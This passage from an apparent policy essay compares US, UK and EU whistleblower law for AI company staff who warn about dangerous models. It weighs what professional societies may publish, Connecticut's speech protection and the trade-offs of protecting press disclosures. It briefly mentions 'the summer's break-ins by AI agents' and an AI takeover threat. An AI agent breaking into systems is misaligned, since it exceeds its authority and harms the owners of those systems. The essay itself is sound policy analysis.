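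The 1998 act protects her British counterpart unless speaking out is itself an offence, for example under the Official Secrets Act. The European Convention on Human Rights may add some protection. In Guja v. Moldova (2008), the European Court of Human Rights sided with a press officer whom the prosecutor's office had dismissed for giving a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference.

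### Why an association is freer than its members

A professional association does not need whistleblower protection, because it has no employer that could dismiss it and usually has not signed a confidentiality agreement. In the United States, the First Amendment also protects it from government retaliation, including indirect retaliation. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which will enforce the RAISE Act, had pressed insurers and banks to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such pressure, if it occurred, would violate the First Amendment.

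An association can sometimes publish what its members could not. The Supreme Court held in Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001) that a radio host could broadcast an illegally made recording about an important public matter because he had no part in making it. An association that encouraged an employee to copy secret files would be in a much weaker position.

A professional society can be liable if it defames a company. Many American societies are charities that may not support election candidates. Competition law also restricts what a society may organise. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids would endanger the public. An AI society could therefore warn that a model is dangerous, but it might break competition law if it told its members to refuse the developer's business.

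Members don't share this freedom. If an AI company's employee votes for her society's statement and her name appears on it, the company can usually dismiss her, just as if she had written it alone. She is no safer if she gives the society a confidential test result, because a private association is not a permitted recipient under any of the American measures. British law would treat that disclosure much like one to a newspaper.

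### Should the law protect public warnings?

US law already protects some public disclosure, although no US AI bill does. Chambers and MacLean both went to the press, and both won under a federal statute. Connecticut has for decades let private employees sue an employer that punishes them for speech that the First Amendment would protect from the government, unless the speech substantially interferes with their work or working relationships. Ganz and Koch, who want stronger protection in almost every other respect, therefore overstate the case when they advise against protecting public disclosure because it is "unprecedented in the US".

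The best argument for protecting public warnings is that officials may be unable to act on lawful dangers. An attorney general can take a company to court for breaking the law, but if the danger is lawful, he may believe the report and still have nothing to enforce. Legislators would have to change the law, and they are more likely to do that if voters know about the danger. Ganz and Koch themselves say that an agency with the power to act is as important as the protection. Without such an agency, a protected report may achieve nothing.

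The authorities may also be the ones reassuring the public, as Michigan's health department was in Flint. Under a president who calls AI takeover a hoax, federal officials may not want to receive a report that contradicts him, let alone publish it.

Companies have legitimate grounds to object to an overly broad law, which Bullock and Arnold warn could let disgruntled employees hand valuable technical secrets to competitors. A secret reported to an official can stay confidential, which is impossible once a newspaper has printed it. A false alarm raised in public can also do damage before anyone corrects it, whereas one sent to an agency takes a few hours of an investigator's time.

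These are good reasons for conditions like Britain's or the EU's. Requiring an employee to try an official channel first, unless the danger is urgent, gives the company and the regulator a chance to show that she is wrong. The ban on personal gain would deny protection to someone who sells the story or bets against the company's shares. Neither law specifies how much technical detail she may reveal, though under the EU directive she must reasonably believe that revealing it is necessary to expose the breach. An American version could adopt that test, which would rarely allow her to reveal the method of an attack.

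Conditions also have a drawback, because an employee can't be sure beforehand that a court will find she met them. "Reasonable in all the circumstances" is a fair test for a judge to apply, but it is frightening for an employee who depends on her salary. Fixed deadlines like the directive's three months are easier to rely on, though three months is a long time to wait if a company plans to release a model next week.

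The practical objection to a broader bill is that it may never pass. Suppose the present bill has a 60% chance of passing and would protect ten important reports a year, while a broader one that also covered the press has a 20% chance and would protect 25. On average, the narrow bill would then protect six reports a year and the broad one five. With figures like these, supporters should pass the narrow bill first and try to widen it later. But the broad bill would come out ahead if its chance of passing were 30%, and nobody can be confident of such figures after the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

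Adding newspapers to the list of permitted recipients would still leave unprotected much of what AI company staff have told the public since 2024, because most of it was judgement and revealed no secrets. Connecticut's approach suits those warnings better, since it protects speech whether or not the speaker discloses anything. Companies would have little ground to object that secrets had been revealed, but they could still argue that a researcher who publicly calls the firm reckless has damaged her working relationships. A court would then have to weigh that damage against the value of the warning.
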